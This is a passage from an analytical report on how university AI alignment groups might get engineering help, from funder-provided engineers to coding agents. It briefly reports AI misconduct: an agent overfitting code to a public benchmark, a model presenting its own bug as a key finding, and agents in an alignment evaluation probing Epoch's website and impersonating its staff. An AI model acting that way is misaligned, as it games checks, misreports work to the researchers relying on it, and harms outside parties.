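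An engineer from a central group may also know little about alignment. Fitzgerald and Turner say that one line of research cannot supply enough work for a whole team, and Newcastle's projects in 2023 covered subjects as different as skin cells and bees. Few universities have enough alignment groups to keep even one or two engineers busy. An engineer new to interpretability could easily miss a silent error like the one Dumas described.

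The group would have to teach the engineer, which takes time from the people who supervise its research. The NSF meeting report notes that engineers work best with clear requirements, which researchers are reluctant to spend time writing. In exploratory work, researchers may not know the requirements until they see the first results. An engineer who already understands language models would need much less guidance, but universities face the strongest competition from AI companies when hiring such engineers.

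## Programmes that award engineers' time to research projects

Some funders award engineers' time much as others award computing time. Researchers submit proposals, reviewers pick the best, and the winners work with an engineer for some months at no charge. A national or worldwide programme could suit alignment groups, which are too few at most universities to keep an engineer busy. AI safety researchers received such an offer in 2026, but nearly all the evidence on the results of such programmes comes from older ones in scientific computing.

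### An offer to AI safety researchers

Schmidt Sciences, founded by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy, offered software engineering support through the Virtual Institute for Scientific Software (VISS) in its 2026 Science of Trustworthy AI call. Applicants could also get computing time or money for it, and credits for using companies' models. Grants were for up to $1 million, or $1 million to $5 million or more for ambitious projects, over one to three years. The topics include why safety training fails in unfamiliar situations and how to oversee systems more capable than people.

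The engineers seem to be a recent addition. The previous year's call, Schmidt Sciences' *Safety in the Inference-Time Compute Paradigm* (2025), offered OpenAI credits and time on the Center for AI Safety's cluster, but no engineers. Those grants were also smaller, at up to $500,000. Tech Policy Lab's *Co-Director receives Schmidt Sciences award* (2026) reports a $300,000 grant for a study of motivated reasoning in language models. At the $156,000 a year assumed earlier, half a year of an engineer's time would add about a quarter to the value of a grant that size.

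Schmidt Sciences does not appear to have published how many safety projects have used VISS engineers, or with what result. Its *Advancing the Fundamental Science of Trustworthy AI* lists earlier safety projects by title only. Applicants to the 2026 call were due to hear back in the summer, so even a group that got an engineer immediately would have had only a few months to produce anything.

The grantees' budgets might be better evidence than their results. According to Schmidt Sciences' *Science of Trustworthy AI Program Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), earlier projects have spent their flexible award money on students, postdocs, software engineering support and cloud computing, among other things. A professor who pays for all of these from one budget has to choose between an engineer and GPUs, which applicants for free computing time did not have to do. A breakdown of that spending would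 test the claim better than any of the surveys, but Schmidt Sciences gives no amounts. The statement may not be about safety grants in particular, because it refers to awards of about three years and the 2025 safety call was for projects of 12 to 18 months.

### How the Virtual Institute works

Schmidt Futures, another of the couple's organisations, launched VISS with centres at Cambridge, Georgia Tech, Johns Hopkins and the University of Washington (Schmidt Futures, 2022). Each university hires its own team of engineers under a professor and an engineering lead. Schmidt Futures staff coordinate the centres and help find projects for them, at first mainly in climate science and astrophysics.

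The whole institute costs $40 million over five years, according to Georgia Tech's *New Software Center Director to Lead Next Wave of Scientific Discovery*. Georgia Tech's share is $11 million, which pays for six engineers, most of them from industry. If that grant also covers five years, it comes to about $367,000 per engineer per year, more than twice the $156,000 assumed so far. Some of the money buys computing equipment, and some posts may have been empty at the start. Still, a funder that lends out engineers evidently has to pay for much more than their salaries.

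The UW eScience Institute's *University of Washington Scientific Software Engineering Center* describes a recent call for AI projects, through which research groups could apply for engineers' help. Researchers submitted a short expression of interest by late November, and the centre promised an answer two weeks later. Work was to begin in the spring and last roughly three to six months. A senior member of the research group has to be available every week to answer questions and review code. The centre also prefers projects with somebody who can maintain the software after the engineers leave.

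The centre does not take on ongoing maintenance or simple programs built around a commercial model such as GPT-5. The rule against such programs could exclude many small safety evaluations, which mostly send questions to a company's model and grade the answers. But holders of a Schmidt safety grant may get different terms.

The best argument for VISS is a piece of software called FTorch. A climate research team asked the Cambridge centre for help putting a machine-learning model inside a climate model, which is awkward because the two are usually written in different programming languages. The engineers solved the problem, noticed that other projects had it too, and turned their solution into a general tool. Schmidt Sciences' *Better Code for Better Climate Science* reports that Germany's national climate computing centre and a major American climate modelling project have since adopted it.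 An engineer employed by a single lab would probably have stopped at the first solution. However, this is the funder's own account of a success, and it doesn't estimate how much time FTorch has saved.

AI safety would be a new subject for most of these engineers. UW eScience Institute's *Scientific Software Engineering Center* lists biodiversity, bioethics, education and natural disasters among the fields it serves. The Washington team built a gateway through which more than 150 people have used language models for research, but sending requests to a model takes different skills from recording and changing its activations.

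VISS may also end too soon for the new grantees. Schmidt Futures set up the centres for an initial five years from 2022, while a three-year safety grant awarded in 2026 would run until 2029. Unless Schmidt Sciences extends the institute, a group could lose its engineers partway through its grant. *Can AI help scientists write code they can trust?* (Hindi, 2026) describes a two-year interview and observation study at the four centres that will provide an independent account of how the engineers work with scientists. However, the study is about the reliability of AI-written code and is unlikely to measure how much research the engineers add.

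### Three older programmes

Britain has awarded engineers' time on its national supercomputer, ARCHER, and its successor, ARCHER2, through the embedded Computational Science and Engineering (eCSE) scheme. EPCC, the University of Edinburgh's supercomputing centre, manages the scheme. Researchers apply in regular rounds, and a panel of specialists in supercomputing and the sciences chooses between them (EPCC, *Better software, better science*, 2017). An award pays for 1 to 36 person-months of work within two years (EPCC, 2024). The engineer can come from the applicant's own university, a central team or a third institution, so a group that already has a suitable person can use the award to keep them.

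*The Embedded CSE (eCSE) software development programme* (Johnson, 2023) reports that the scheme supported 169 projects with 1,633 person-months of work in its first ten years, an average of nearly ten person-months each. The first 100 projects cost about £6 million for 973 person-months, or roughly £6,200 per person-month.

In the United States, XSEDE coordinated access to NSF-funded supercomputers from 2011 to 2022. Its Extended Collaborative Support Service also lent experts to research groups, typically for several months' worth of work per project. Professors applied for this help through the same kind of review as for computing time. *Use of accounting concepts to study research* (Stewart, Costa and colleagues, 2023) reports that XSEDE employed 212 people, equivalent to about 92 full-time staff. Most worked for XSEDE part-time and stayed at their own universities, so it could offer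 a wider range of specialists than any one university could afford. An alignment programme could borrow the few engineers who know interpretability in the same way.

The Netherlands eScience Center employs engineers and lends them to researchers at Dutch institutions, who compete by submitting a short proposal and then a full one. Maastricht University Library lists a maximum award of €224,000 in the 2024 call, all of it in engineers' time, or about 2.3 person-years. That is about €60 an hour if a person-year is still 1,620 hours, as in the centre's *Collaboration in Innovative Technologies Call 2021* (2021). Slides by the Netherlands eScience Center (2022) mention 15 to 20 larger projects a year. The centre prefers to improve existing software and requires the researcher's institution to promise in writing that somebody will maintain the result.

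No estimate of speed-ups or of money or time saved seems to be available for the Dutch centre. Dialogic's *Evaluatie investeringen digitale onderzoeksinfrastructuur*, which evaluated a wider national plan, found that researchers appreciated the plan's results, but that the eScience Center and other bodies were offering support side by side. It recommended preventing overlap. EPCC and XSEDE have both tried to value their engineers' achievements, in very different ways.

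### Computing time saved

Many eCSE projects made existing programs faster. EPCC's *eCSE programme* (2018) reports savings of about £21 million in computing time from the £6 million spent under ARCHER, or £3.50 for every pound. A saving of this kind is the product of three numbers:

saving = f × U × p

Here f is the fraction by which the engineer cuts the program's computing time, U is the number of computing hours the program would otherwise have used, and p is the price per hour. An engineer can measure f in an afternoon by running the old and new versions on the same problem. U depends on how many people use the program and for how long, and has little to do with the quality of the engineering.

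One eCSE project shows how much U matters. Engineers cut the running time of a model of marine life and chemistry by up to 4%, according to ARCHER2's *Chemistry and Materials*. The average ARCHER project cost £60,000. At that price, a 4% gain pays for itself only if the program would otherwise have used at least £1.5 million of computing time. A model that many research groups run for years might use that much, but most research code never will.

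EPCC admits that the measurements are "tricky". The £21 million was not a cash saving, because researchers used the hours they saved to run more simulations. The saving is worth £21 million only if those extra simulations were worth what the machine time cost. But the figure also leaves out projects that added features or made a program easier to use. Its size suggests that optimising heavily used programs was a good investment, even if the true return was half as large.

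*The scientific and economic impacts of ARCHER2* (Herr, 2025), an evaluation by the consultancy London Economics, estimates a much bigger return of £8.30 in benefits per pound of public money, but this covers the supercomputer and all the research done on it. About 87% of the benefit comes from assumptions about how academic research helps the wider economy. The evaluation does help compare the cost of engineers' time with that of the whole service. ARCHER2 has supported 93 eCSE projects with 1,114 person-months, which at the older price would cost about £6.9 million, or 7% of the service's £99.6 million cost. At NDIF, by contrast, engineering and hardware appear to cost about the same.

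XSEDE's most impressive saving came from LIGO, the observatory that detected gravitational waves. In 2013 its leaders estimated they needed about $75 million of new hardware to analyse their data. NSF would not pay and sent them to XSEDE. Engineers from both organisations sped up the software and reorganised the analysis, and LIGO finished the work without buying the hardware. Stewart and colleagues credit XSEDE with half the avoided cost, $37.5 million.

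Engineering clearly replaced a great deal of hardware here. But the $75 million estimate came from people who were asking for the money, and NSF had already refused to spend it. Without XSEDE, NSF might have given in, as Stewart and colleagues think likely, or LIGO might have analysed less data or found its own engineers.

### Researchers' time saved

For most of XSEDE's work there was no such measure, so Stewart and colleagues relied largely on people's estimates of their own time. They calculated the return for the seven project years from July 2014 to August 2021 as

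return = market value of the services delivered / cost of delivering them

To estimate the value of lending an expert, XSEDE staff asked the professor after each project how many person-months the group would have needed to make the same progress alone. Stewart and colleagues capped the answers at 24 months and also entered 24 months for professors who said they could not have done the project at all.

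They then multiplied the months saved by the cost of labour. The conservative estimate used the average salary of a computational scientist plus benefits, and the "best available" estimate used a consultant's fee of $250 an hour. The table shows both estimates for a project that saved 24 months, using salaries from the last year of the study. The first row adds a lower estimate, based on the $1,500 a week assumed earlier for a doctoral student.

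| Whose time the project saved | Price per year | Value of 24 months |
|---|---|---|
| A doctoral student's | $78,000 | $156,000 |
| An average computational scientist's | $197,600 | $395,300 |
| A consultant's | $500,000 | $1,000,000 |

One professor's answer can therefore be worth $156,000 or $1 million. The lowest price is often the most realistic for a university group, because a student would otherwise have done the work.

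In the conservative estimate, XSEDE's services were worth $38.8 million a year on average and cost $20.7 million, a return of $1.87 per dollar spent. Administrative support for the supercomputing centres made up $19.3 million of the value, a figure again based on the centres' own estimates of staff time saved. Support for researchers, mainly the loan of experts, made up $13.6 million. The remaining $5.9 million was for software and system administration, nearly all of it for LIGO.

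The next table recalculates that figure with different assumptions.

| Assumption | Return per dollar |
|---|---|
| Conservative estimate, as published | 1.87 |
| LIGO left out | 1.61 |
| LIGO left out, support for researchers worth half as much | 1.28 |
| LIGO and support for researchers both left out | 0.96 |

XSEDE would still return more than it cost even if professors reported twice the time they actually saved. The published "best available" return is much higher, at 3.24, but about 97% of the added value comes from putting a higher price on support such as consulting and training, not from providing more of it.

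Even the conservative figure covers everything XSEDE did, much of which was running the network, so it does not isolate the return on lending out engineers. It also compares XSEDE with buying the same services elsewhere, which does not show whether the money produced more research than GPUs would have. Stewart and colleagues say they did not in general consider what would have happened without XSEDE.

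The professors' answers are also hard to check, since no professor did the same project both with and without the engineers' help. Stewart and colleagues trust the answers because people who win grants are used to estimating effort. But the professors were answering the organisation that had just given them free help, and they might want more. The 24 months for "impossible" projects may be too low if the results were important. The figure may also be far too high, because a group that could not do one project would have done another, and the gain is the difference between the two.

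Several of the paper's authors worked for XSEDE, and Indiana University says that XSEDE began funding the study in 2019. However, they settled the prices before calculating any returns, and they published their data.

### What carries over to alignment groups

The savings in computing time carry over least to alignment research. LIGO's software and the marine model had many users and ran for years, while an alignment experiment may run for a week. On four GPUs at $2 an hour each, that week costs $1,344. The smallest eCSE award, one person-month, would cost about $13,000 at the price assumed here for an engineer. Even if the engineer made the experiment run instantly, the group would have to repeat it about ten times to recover that cost.

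Time saved for researchers is more promising. At the prices assumed here, lending an engineer pays off if each engineer-week saves the group more than two student-weeks. Suppose a student would need ten weeks to build a reliable way of recording activations from a 70-billion-parameter model, and an engineer can do it in three. The group saves $15,000 of the student's time for $9,000. If the student could have done it in five weeks, the same $9,000 would save only $7,500 of the student's time. At Georgia Tech's apparent cost of $367,000 a year, each engineer-week would have to save nearly five student-weeks.

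A funder could find out cheaply which of these cases is typical. It could ask XSEDE's question before and after the project, compare the answers with the weeks the engineer spent, and value the time at a student's rate. Better still, it could offer an engineer to a random half of the suitable applicants and compare how long the two groups' projects take.

Long awards suit alignment research poorly. A Dutch project of two and a half years could outlast the method it was meant to support. Washington's awards of one or two quarters would be about the right length. British alignment groups may also have been able to apply for engineers' time, since EPCC's *A new programme of GPU software development eCSE calls* invited software for the UK's national AI services.

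The rules on maintenance are a bigger obstacle. Washington rejects ongoing maintenance, and the Dutch centre expects the researcher's institution to take it over. This is sensible for programmes meant to help new projects each year, but it excludes the kind of upkeep that was so hard to fund for TransformerLens. A six-month loan of an engineer could have covered that library's redesign, but somebody would still have had to maintain it afterwards.

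Some safety research needs are closer to the marine model than to the one-week experiment. A separate 2026 call, Schmidt Sciences' *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, describes realistic test environments for large numbers of interacting AI agents as "the first major bottleneck" in that area. Such an environment must record what many agents do over long periods, contain dangerous behaviour and let different groups repeat each other's experiments. One group would struggle to justify building it for a single paper, but a team of engineers could build it once for dozens of groups, as the Cambridge centre did with FTorch. Each group would still need computing time or model credits to run capable agents in it.

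## Coding agents as a source of engineering labour

A coding agent is an AI system that writes, runs and corrects code over many steps with little supervision. A student can start using one without writing a proposal or waiting for a university to fill a post. By April 2026, agents could finish some coding tasks that take people weeks, according to METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. Engineering has therefore become much cheaper since the Georgetown survey in 2022, and some groups that needed an engineer then may not need one now. Whether a group still needs one depends on which parts of the work agents do well and what the group runs short of next.

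### Work that agents can take over

Agents do best when a computer can check the result, as it can for much of the engineering in the refusal experiment. If a job script fails to start the model on four GPUs, it stops with an error message that the agent can read and act on. The agent can also test whether code that records activations returns 8,192 numbers per layer for each token.

OpenAI's staff delegate research tasks to agents, and the company says the agents complete 46% of those that would take a person two to four hours (The Rundown AI, *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks*, 2026). Researchers probably delegate the tasks that suit agents, so agents may complete a smaller share of all research tasks of that length.

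Agents can also port code, or adapt it to a different system. *Research Software Engineers in the Age of GenAI*, a May 2026 article by Druskat, Barker and colleagues from the Research Software Alliance, lists porting among the more complex tasks that agents can handle. The Ansbach team's move from NVIDIA to AMD GPUs needed only modest code changes, which an agent could probably make now. But an agent could not have changed the university cluster's ban on Docker or its time limit on jobs.

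Profiling, which means finding the steps that make a program slow, used to need a specialist. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which people had eight hours of active work to speed up a fine-tuning script. METR randomly assigned them one of two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. People using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight. Everyone used AI, so the pilot shows how fast agents are improving but not how much time they save compared with an engineer working alone.

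The software engineer Dan Luu thinks that anyone who can type a few sentences can now do performance work that once took rare skills. Luu's *There's no reason for software to be slow anymore* describes an agent that spent a month speeding up a program that searches text for patterns. The agent overfitted the program to a public benchmark, and performance on other tests became acceptable only after Luu's team told it that they were holding back a separate benchmark. The agent did the specialist's work, but it still needed a person who knew how that work might go wrong.

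Coding agents may make optimisation worthwhile for small groups for the first time, because they make profiling cheaper. In the earlier calculation, a group with a $10,000 compute bill had to cut it by 30% to cover the cost of a week of an engineer's time. If a student with an agent can do the same work in a day, at a cost of about $300, a 3% cut is enough.

### Work that people still have to do

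The research group Epoch AI tested agents on its own work. Six models attempted 11 realistic tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Epoch judged the results by the standards it sets for its employees. The best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). They were better at coding and data analysis than at tasks that needed judgement. They could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into workable experiments.

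Coding agents can mistake a bug in an experiment for a finding, which would be particularly dangerous in alignment research. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. A student who used an agent to study refusals could make the same mistake if the code counted missing answers as refusals. The student might not notice, because the code would not crash and the result might look interesting.

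Newer models have not removed the problem. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) found that none of six models met Epoch's standard for employees. Still, Epoch has already handed part of its basic chart-making to AI, and an agent can save a group a lot of time even if its work needs corrections.

Benchmarks of research engineering also show fast progress on work that a computer can check. METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on such tasks, mainly because of its results in a contest to train a small language model quickly. METR thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research and development. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen, 2026) concludes from early results on a new test that AI cannot yet do so.

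The benchmark in *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) covers 11 fields, including alignment and software engineering. The best model scored 12% overall in early November. GPT-6.2 Astra took the lead later that month but did badly at software engineering, according to *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026). The benchmark's designers wanted tasks at the limit of what models can do, so a low score is weak evidence of how well a model would write the routine code in a student's project. Scores may also go out of date quickly. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, add that these abilities are becoming harder to measure.

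Shared libraries need more than code that works. METR's *Notes* reported in March 2026 that project maintainers would reject about half of the changes written by recent agents that had passed the tests in a standard benchmark of software repairs. A TransformerLens maintainer has to consider how a change will affect hundreds of dependent projects and the next model somebody adds. Today's agents would probably do better than those in the study, but somebody still has to decide what the library should accept.

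There seem to be no good data on how well agents administer clusters. They can diagnose a failed job, but changing quotas or restarting a shared service affects other people's work, so operators have reason to be careful about letting agents do either. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists an incident report about agents that, during another company's alignment evaluation, probed Epoch's website for weaknesses in October 2026 and impersonated Epoch staff. The agents did not reach any private data.

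### Twice as many changes at one company

In June 2025, the technology chief of a mid-sized software company set a goal of using AI to double the number of pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a set of code changes that a developer submits for review before it is added to the shared code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal et al., 2026) covers 802 developers at the company from January 2024 to April 2026. The average number of monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many.

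Because developers started using AI at different times, He and colleagues could compare each developer's change in output with that of coworkers whose AI use stayed the same in those months. They estimated that AI use at its April 2026 level raised output 1.46-fold. The rest of the increase occurred across all developers at once, and the researchers could not determine from the data how much of it came from AI. The size of the effect is also uncertain because developers chose when to start using the tools and how heavily to use them. Two other statistical methods gave smaller estimates for the effect of adoption.

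The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, so the developers don't seem to have met the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain. The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes did not rise, which suggests that quality did not collapse.

The drawback was in code review. Each reviewer had to handle about twice as many pull requests, and the share reviewed by at least one person fell from 89% to 68%. The share with automated review rose from about 19% to 84%, while the share with a written human comment fell from 39% to 21%.

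How often changes are undone is also a weaker measure of quality in research than in business. Customers complain when a product breaks, but a wrong result about a language model may go unnoticed until somebody tries to repeat the experiment. The silent error that Dumas caught in interpretability code would have shown up in these figures only if someone had found it and undone the change.

Alignment groups may gain more from AI tools than the company did, because most alignment code is new. At the company, AI adoption raised output by 44% in code projects started since 2022 but by only 12% in older ones, and the latter estimate is statistically uncertain. However, the company did not limit spending on AI tools, and He and colleagues regard their results as an upper bound for the industry.

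### Much more code, a few more releases

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) looked beyond a single company by combining public records from GitHub, the main website for sharing code, with Microsoft's data on the AI tools that more than 100,000 developers used. They matched each developer who adopted a tool with one who had been similarly active in the same week a year earlier, when fewer people used AI. The table shows the combined effect of three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone.

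| Measure | Level after adoption, compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

The 2.8-fold increase in coding activity is the 180% rise that news reports often quote. Eastwood's *AI boosts worker productivity*, written for MIT Sloan, explains that the figure for releases leaves out agents that work alone because they cannot release software themselves. Without those agents, commits still rose by 140%, compared with 30% for releases. More new apps appeared in the app stores that Demirer and colleagues studied, but total use of new apps did not increase.

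Neither study was a randomised trial, and such trials have become hard to run. METR's first trial found that AI tools made experienced developers about 20% slower in early 2025. METR started a larger trial in August 2025, but Becker, Rush and colleagues considered the results unreliable, mainly because more developers refused to take part if they might have to work without AI (*We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, 2026). The refusals suggest that the tools have become much more useful since the first trial, though developers can misjudge how much time they save.

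### Why output rises less than code

Demirer and colleagues explain the gap with a chain of stages, each of which needs code from the previous stage and human work, such as reviewing that code. They estimate that the elasticity of substitution between the two, which measures how easily one can replace the other, is 0.25. At zero, the inputs are needed in fixed proportions, as in the opening formula for experiments, so 0.25 means extra code is a poor substitute for human work.

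A simplified version with one stage and equal weights shows the effect. Let X be the amount of code and H the amount of human work, both equal to 1 before AI. Output is then

Y = (½X⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

where the exponent −3 follows from the elasticity of 0.25. If code rises to 2.8 and human work stays the same, output rises only to 1.24. Even unlimited code would raise it only to 1.26. Human work, meanwhile, becomes more valuable. Before AI, 1% more of it raised output by 0.5%, but once code has reached 2.8, it raises output by almost 1%.

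People's work in an alignment group includes choosing the question, designing the experiment and deciding whether to believe the result. Agents that write code 2.8 times as fast would therefore make an experienced supervisor's time more valuable, even if they left nothing for a junior programmer to do.

People also use agents for tasks they would otherwise have skipped, which METR calls task substitution. If an agent spends an hour building a dashboard that would have taken a student a week, the student has not gained a week of research if nobody needed the dashboard. In a METR survey, 349 technical workers put the gain in the value of their work at a median of 1.4 to 2 times, though METR doubts the gain is that large.

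The gain could be bigger in a well-equipped AI company. Anthropic reported that its contributors merge eight times as much code per day as they did before AI. Thomas Kwa of METR argues that, under standard economic assumptions, this implies coding agents alone have more than doubled individual researchers' productivity there. That would be a large gain, though much smaller than the rise in code.

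### What research software engineers report

RSEs describe a similar change at universities. In 17 interviews with Bock and colleagues, RSEs and their managers said that scientists now solve simpler problems with AI and bring RSEs harder ones. They also said that RSEs have to review more "AI slop", or poor AI-written code, from scientists and other RSEs. These impressions are preliminary, and Bock and colleagues don't count how many people shared them, but they fit the company's experience, where writing code became easier and checking it took up more capacity.

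Druskat and colleagues argue that research software engineers (RSEs) will remain valuable. Their article came out of a March 2026 workshop in Edinburgh, where 36 people from the research software community discussed generative AI. They accept that researchers can now write software they couldn't write before. But they think RSEs get more out of the same tools because RSEs know how to specify, structure and test a program. Researchers without that experience may come to rely on code they do not understand, which could introduce errors into their results. RSEs would therefore write less code and spend more time on specifications and checking.

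This is plausible, but most of the authors lead or work in RSE groups, and they offer an argument rather than measurements. He and colleagues found no significant difference in the gain between junior and senior engineers. That seems to conflict with the view, shared by MATS's interviewees, that experienced people benefit more. Both can be true if juniors produce just as many extra changes but worse ones, which a count of pull requests would not reveal.

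The argument also leaves open how many RSEs a university needs. If agents let one engineer support six labs instead of three, each engineer becomes more valuable, but the university could manage with half as many. It might equally hire more, because each lab's share of the cost of an engineer would fall. Princeton's group has not shrunk so far, and had the equivalent of 37 full-time staff in May 2026.

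### What a group runs short of next

No university alignment lab appears to have published how agents have changed its output or what it spends on them. The invented group introduced earlier illustrates how the constraint might move. It had 40 engineer-weeks and 20,000 GPU-hours a year, and each experiment took two engineer-weeks and 500 GPU-hours. Suppose also that its senior members have time to check 30 experiments a year. The table applies the two estimates from He and colleagues, assuming that experiments speed up as much as pull requests did, and also shows a fourfold gain.

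| Gain in engineering speed | Engineering allows | Review allows | Compute allows | Experiments completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 30 | 40 | 20 |
| 1.46 times | 29 | 30 | 40 | 29 |
| 2.09 times | 42 | 30 | 40 | 30 |
| 4 times | 80 | 30 | 40 | 30 |

Under the lower estimate, engineering labour is still narrowly the limit. Under the higher one, review becomes the limit, and faster coding no longer increases output. If AI-written code takes 20% longer to check, the group can review only 25 experiments, so agents raise its output by only a quarter, however fast they write code.

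Human code review is already declining in open-source AI research software. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), a study of code review in public repositories, covers 54,000 to 162,000 accepted pull requests per quarter. People other than the author formally reviewed about 80% of those without signs of AI use. The rate for AI-written ones was typically 8 percentage points lower, but weighting the results by contributor removed the gap. The review rate fell below 30% for "fleet operators", presumably people who run many agents at once. Human reviewers also wrote fewer comments per thousand lines on all kinds of pull request.

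If review is the limit, the right hire depends on what reviewers spend their time on. If they mostly check whether code does what the student intended, the group still needs an experienced engineer, though more for judgement than for writing code. The engineer can do this checking and set up automated tests that catch common faults. But if reviewers spend most of their time deciding whether an experiment answers its question, the group needs another senior researcher. An engineer who knows little about alignment could easily approve well-written code for a badly designed experiment.

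If the group in the table finds enough reviewers, compute becomes the limit. The group would stop at 40 experiments, and 20 more would take another 10,000 GPU-hours, which would cost $20,000 at the assumed price. Companies with plenty of GPUs can go much further. OpenAI's research staff run agents for the equivalent of 3.1 working days for every day a person works, though Popular AI's *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day* (2026) points out that this measures running time, not results. A university group that ran as many agents would soon fill its four GPUs with their experiments.

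Agents can also relieve a shortage of compute. The second invented group had only 5,000 GPU-hours, enough for ten experiments. If a student and an agent can halve the GPU-hours per experiment in two weeks, the group can run 20. The student's time would cost about $3,000, while buying enough GPU-hours for ten more experiments without that work would cost $10,000. Tuning the code doesn't help a group whose model is too large for its GPUs.

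Coding agents also cost money. At the company that He and colleagues studied, spending on Claude Code, its main coding agent, reached $856 per developer per month in April 2026. At that rate, a group of four would pay about $41,000 a year, slightly more than the cost of 20,000 GPU-hours. This is about a quarter of an engineer's annual cost, and it pays for itself if the agent saves each student three days a month. But for a professor with a small grant and free access to university GPUs, the agent bill may be the largest computing expense.

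The price of a given level of benchmark performance is falling fast. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites an Epoch AI estimate that it may be falling 10- to 1,000-fold a year, depending on the level. If coding prices fell at the slowest of these rates, the $41,000 worth of work would cost about $4,100 a year later. The paper also cites estimates of 24.5-fold a year for one mathematics test but only 3.2-fold for another, so the saving could be smaller.

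Bills can rise even as prices fall, because people use agents more and switch to better models. At He and colleagues' company, spending per developer rose about twentyfold in the nine months to April 2026, while pull requests per developer rose only 1.7-fold. A university group can cap its spending by using cheaper models for routine code and saving the best ones for difficult problems. It has less control over the price of GPU time since, according to Epoch AI, demand for AI chips still exceeds supply.
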